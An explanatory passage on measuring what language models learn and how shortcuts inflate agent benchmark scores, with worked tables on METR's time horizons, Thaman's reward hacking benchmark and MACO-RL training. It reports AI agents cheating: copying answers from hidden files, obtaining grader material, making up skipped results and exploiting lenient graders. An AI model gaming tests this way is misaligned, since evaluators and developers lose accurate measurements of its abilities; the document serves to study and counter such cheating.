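| 8 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

The subtraction gives 8 points in every row, but the amount learned ranges from 0 to 20.

The second row could occur if the model replaces an old habit with something better. Shao and colleagues' results show some sign of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up writing code in nearly every answer when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards, it also wrote more code at first, but then gradually wrote less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. The two versions seem to have reached their scores in partly different ways.

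The result in the third row could occur because correct rewards are better than random ones at finding and strengthening an ability that the model rarely shows. The OLMo-2 checkpoint that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones already solved 2.5 percent of the problems. We can't tell from the small gain with random rewards whether the correct rewards taught it arithmetic or made a rare success common, as rewards did with the film quotation in Clay and colleagues' experiment.

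The difference also depends on the test and the prompt. On the 2024 AIME problems it was 5.1 points instead of 7.7. Both gains would probably have been much smaller if the untrained model had started at 68.8 percent, as it did with the Latin text.

The control is more informative when random rewards produce a large gain. The model can then improve that much without finding out which answers are correct, so a similar gain with correct rewards is poor evidence that those rewards taught it anything new. A small gain from random rewards makes it more plausible that the model learned from the correct rewards, but doesn't establish it.

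Wu and colleagues tested for new ability by comparing the trained Qwen model with the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one on each of their new arithmetic problems. The trained model exceeded that level after training with correct rewards but not with random ones. This comparison is better evidence of learning than the 7.7 points, because it uses fresh problems and allows for abilities that the untrained model shows only occasionally. But 16 attempts can miss a rare ability, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has an 85 percent chance of failing all 16.

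## Closing shortcuts in tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent can search the web, run programs, and read and change files, and any of these may let it earn a task's score without doing the intended work. It might find a published solution or a file containing the expected answers. It might also notice a regularity in the test data, use feedback on its attempts to work out which answers score well, or interfere with the scoring program. All of these are shortcuts, as eating the mold was for the NetHack agent that was supposed to look for the Oracle.

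Contamination, where the test problems were in the model's training data, can also inflate scores, but a tester can't easily remove what the model learned from them. If the agent finds an answer in its environment during the test, the tester can remove that answer and run the agent again.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses *protocol* to mean everything that turns an agent's work into a score, including the files and tools the agent can use and the program that grades it. A protocol is valid if an agent can't succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure.

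Before calling a score misleading, evaluators check that the protocol made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers and then ignores it hasn't inflated its score. A faulty grader can inflate a score without any trick by the agent, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission.

### How much a shortcut adds

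Shao, Chen and colleagues define the inflation of a score as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. Measuring G is therefore a removal test in which the easy reward is a shortcut.

Each model has its own inflation, so a comparison of two models needs four scores, as it did in the forest. Here are some invented ones, in percent:

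| Model | Shortcut open | Shortcut closed | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| New | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| New minus old | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The new model appears to have gained 20 points, but 15 of them come from using the shortcut more, and it gains 5 when the shortcut is closed.

Real models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety put the probability of cheating at 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 percent for Grok. These figures don't measure how much shortcuts inflate scores, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved anyway.

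Shao, Chen and colleagues calculated the inflation in five cases, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

| Test | What inflated the score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A flaw in the scoring process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback revealed the hidden target | 0.835 |
| Test of causal discovery | A regularity in the data gave away the answer | 0.621 |
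| Frontier Science | Agents found the paper that contained the solution | 0.447 |

The table could include only cases with a second score for comparison, so it shows how large the inflation can be rather than how large it usually is.

The Frontier Science figure is also less certain than it looks. It is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403), although Shao, Chen and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks. Runs that never found the paper may have been worse in other ways too, for instance because the agent gave up early. Rerunning the agents without access to the papers would avoid this problem.

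Their counts for Frontier Science show how much a comparison between models can depend on shortcuts. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 each made 480 attempts. We calculated the second row from the share of passing runs that the audit flagged as misleading.

| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passing runs | 283 (59.0%) | 211 (44.0%) | 15.0 |
| Passing runs that the audit did not flag | 99 (20.6%) | 64 (13.3%) | 7.3 |

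GPT-5.5's lead shrinks by about half. The audit used a language model as judge, which caught 29 of the 38 runs in a hand-checked sample that had copied from a source, so the second row probably still includes some copied solutions. The audit also counts every flagged run as a failure, although the agent might have solved some of those problems without the paper.

### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

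The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, faced the same difficulty in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. The model attempts more than a hundred software tasks, six times each. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic scale of task length, such a curve has the form

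p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* = *h*, the chance of success is one half.

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, run with the agent software METR used, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. In one task, the model obtained hidden material that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

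| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and it doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

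The model's rank against others also depends on which rule is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

### Why rescoring can't replace a rerun

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut. It might have succeeded, since a model can take an answer just because that is quicker than working it out. The rule could also give a new model a lower score than an old one because it cheats more often, even if it is better at the tasks.

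Counting the run as a success assumes the opposite. Discarding it changes the mix of tasks, because models cheat more often on some tasks than on others.

Suppose that an agent makes 60 attempts at short tasks and 40 at long ones.

| Tasks | Honest successes | Honest failures | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Long | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The agent scores 59 percent if shortcuts count as failures and 79 percent if they count as successes. If the tester discards the shortcuts, the agent scores 59 out of 80, or 74 percent. Discarding them also makes the test easier, because long tasks drop from 40 percent of the attempts to 25 percent.

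Suppose the tester closes the shortcut and repeats those 20 attempts. If the agent solves a quarter of them, as it does with its other long tasks, it gets five more successes and scores 64 percent, which none of the three rules gives. The score could also be close to 59 percent if the agent took shortcuts only when it was stuck, or close to 79 percent if it took them only to save time.

The result of a rerun will fall between the lowest and highest scores if the tester caught every shortcut and closing them doesn't affect the other attempts. METR's corresponding figures are 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, which are too far apart to be much use.

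Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which makes the time horizon harder to estimate. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of one-hour tasks. In the formula above, its horizon is 10 hours if β is 0.6 and 32 hours if β is 0.4. Results on long tasks would normally show which is closer to the truth. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on the slope β, which the remaining tasks may not determine well. This helps explain why the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

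To measure the gain over an earlier model, METR would have to repair the tasks where it found shortcuts and run both models on the repaired versions. METR says a full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including time for people to review suspicious runs.

METR instead used benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This judgement is reasonable, though shortcuts could have affected those benchmarks too.

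METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once it has an estimate it can stand behind, and in early September 2026 its log of published estimates had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, METR published a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks could let METR measure a horizon of 71 hours, but if a model found shortcuts in them, METR would again have to decide how to count its runs.

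### When closing shortcuts barely changes the score

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Agents could solve each task honestly or take shortcuts, such as using information meant for the grader or making up the result of a step they had skipped. Thaman then closed many of these shortcuts by varying the intermediate results, checking each step, grading more strictly and limiting which files the agents could read.

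| | Shortcuts open | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an exploit | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Successful runs | 83.2% | 82.8% |

The inflation was therefore only 0.4 percentage points. Thaman's figures imply roughly 3,000 scored steps in each condition. If those steps were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.3 points, so on average the original success rates were close to what the agents could achieve without the shortcuts.

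One reason is that some agents took shortcuts on tasks they could do without them. In one run, OpenAI's o3 copied an answer from a file not mentioned in the task. When Thaman put the file out of reach, o3 solved the task without copying the answer.

Other shortcuts had never raised the success rate. Thaman recorded exploits and success separately and determined success by recomputing the results on hidden data outside the agent's workspace. An agent that made up its results could therefore pass the checks it could see and still fail the task.

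If Thaman had counted every run with an exploit as a failure, as METR usually does, the original success rate could have dropped by as much as 6.5 points, to 76.7 percent. Closing the shortcuts lowered it by only 0.4 points, so METR's rule could have made the agents look considerably worse than they were on these tasks.

We can't assume the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.4 points is an average across models whose exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, and the exploit rate rose for every model, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Successful honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. When an honest solution takes more work, an agent that took a shortcut seems less likely to have succeeded without it. METR's longest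 tasks take a human expert at least eight hours.

### Shortcuts during training

An open shortcut can do more damage during training than in a test, because the agent learns from the rewards it brings. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of work, including adding features to existing software in an environment called CodeWorld. Some attempts in CodeWorld succeeded by copying code that the model had been asked to write itself.

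In one early training run, copying occurred in 12.33 percent of all attempts and 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Rewarding those copied attempts trained the model to look for existing code. At most 0.1233/0.4284, or about 29 percent, of all attempts therefore earned a reward, and at most 16.5 percent earned one without copying.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaked solutions and spare copies of the code. They also isolated the files that test the agent's work and restored the originals before grading, so the agent couldn't affect its score by changing the tests. They don't compare scores on the same tasks before and after these repairs, so we can't calculate how much the shortcuts inflated the scores.

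Closing a shortcut partway through training is a case of environment drift, so the developer has to compare the earlier and later checkpoints in the repaired environment.

Comparing scores from different testers raises a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and its score rose from 70.2 to 79.0 percent. They took Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0 percent from an outside leaderboard. Agents in their own experiments had exploited shortcuts on this benchmark, so the 18-point gap between the two models is hard to interpret unless the leaderboard's tests closed the same shortcuts.

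A lenient grader was harder to fix. For office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, a language model helped decide the reward. One attempt earned full marks even though the software had rejected 90 of the agent's tool calls over 144 turns. The agent's tool use got worse until its reward collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues first restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a small penalty for each malformed call. When performance deteriorated again, they shortened the attempts, but the reward later collapsed once more. They then ended each attempt at its first malformed call and gave it no reward. They also required the grader to base credit on evidence that the agent's actions had worked. After the last repair, training stayed stable for 100 steps.

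### What closing a shortcut can miss or take away

A tester can close only the shortcuts that someone has found. In January, METR (2026) changed or removed some of its tasks, partly because they were easy to exploit. Five months later, GPT-5.6 Sol still found enough shortcuts in the revised set to make its score unusable. A stronger agent may discover a shortcut that no earlier agent used, so the tester has to look again with each new model.

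Closing one kind of shortcut may also leave most of the others open. In Thaman's experiments, stricter grading alone reduced exploits by 41.5 percent, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9 percent. All the measures together reduced them by 87.7 percent.

Two people can estimate how many shortcuts remain by searching independently and applying a method ecologists use to count animals. If one person finds 12 shortcuts, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is left. This estimate will be too low if some shortcuts are hard for anyone to notice.

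Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can help. METR also thinks that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat. But an instruction leaves the shortcut in place, and one model may follow it more faithfully than another. The tester should give both models the same instructions and still check what they did.

Closing a shortcut can also take away help the agent is allowed to use. In software repair, an agent has to read the project's files, although it shouldn't find the finished fix among them. If the tester blocks web access to hide a published solution, the agent also loses the manuals that a human programmer would consult. If the claim is that an agent can answer scientific questions by any available means, finding the right paper may be part of the skill.

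Suppose cutting off the web lowers an agent's score by 15 points on tasks with published solutions. If it lowers the score by 6 points on similar tasks without published solutions, then legitimate help, such as manuals, was worth about 6 points, and the shortcut accounts for the other 9. This assumes the agent relies on legitimate help equally in both sets of tasks. Blocking only the pages that contain solutions would be more direct, if the tester can find them all.
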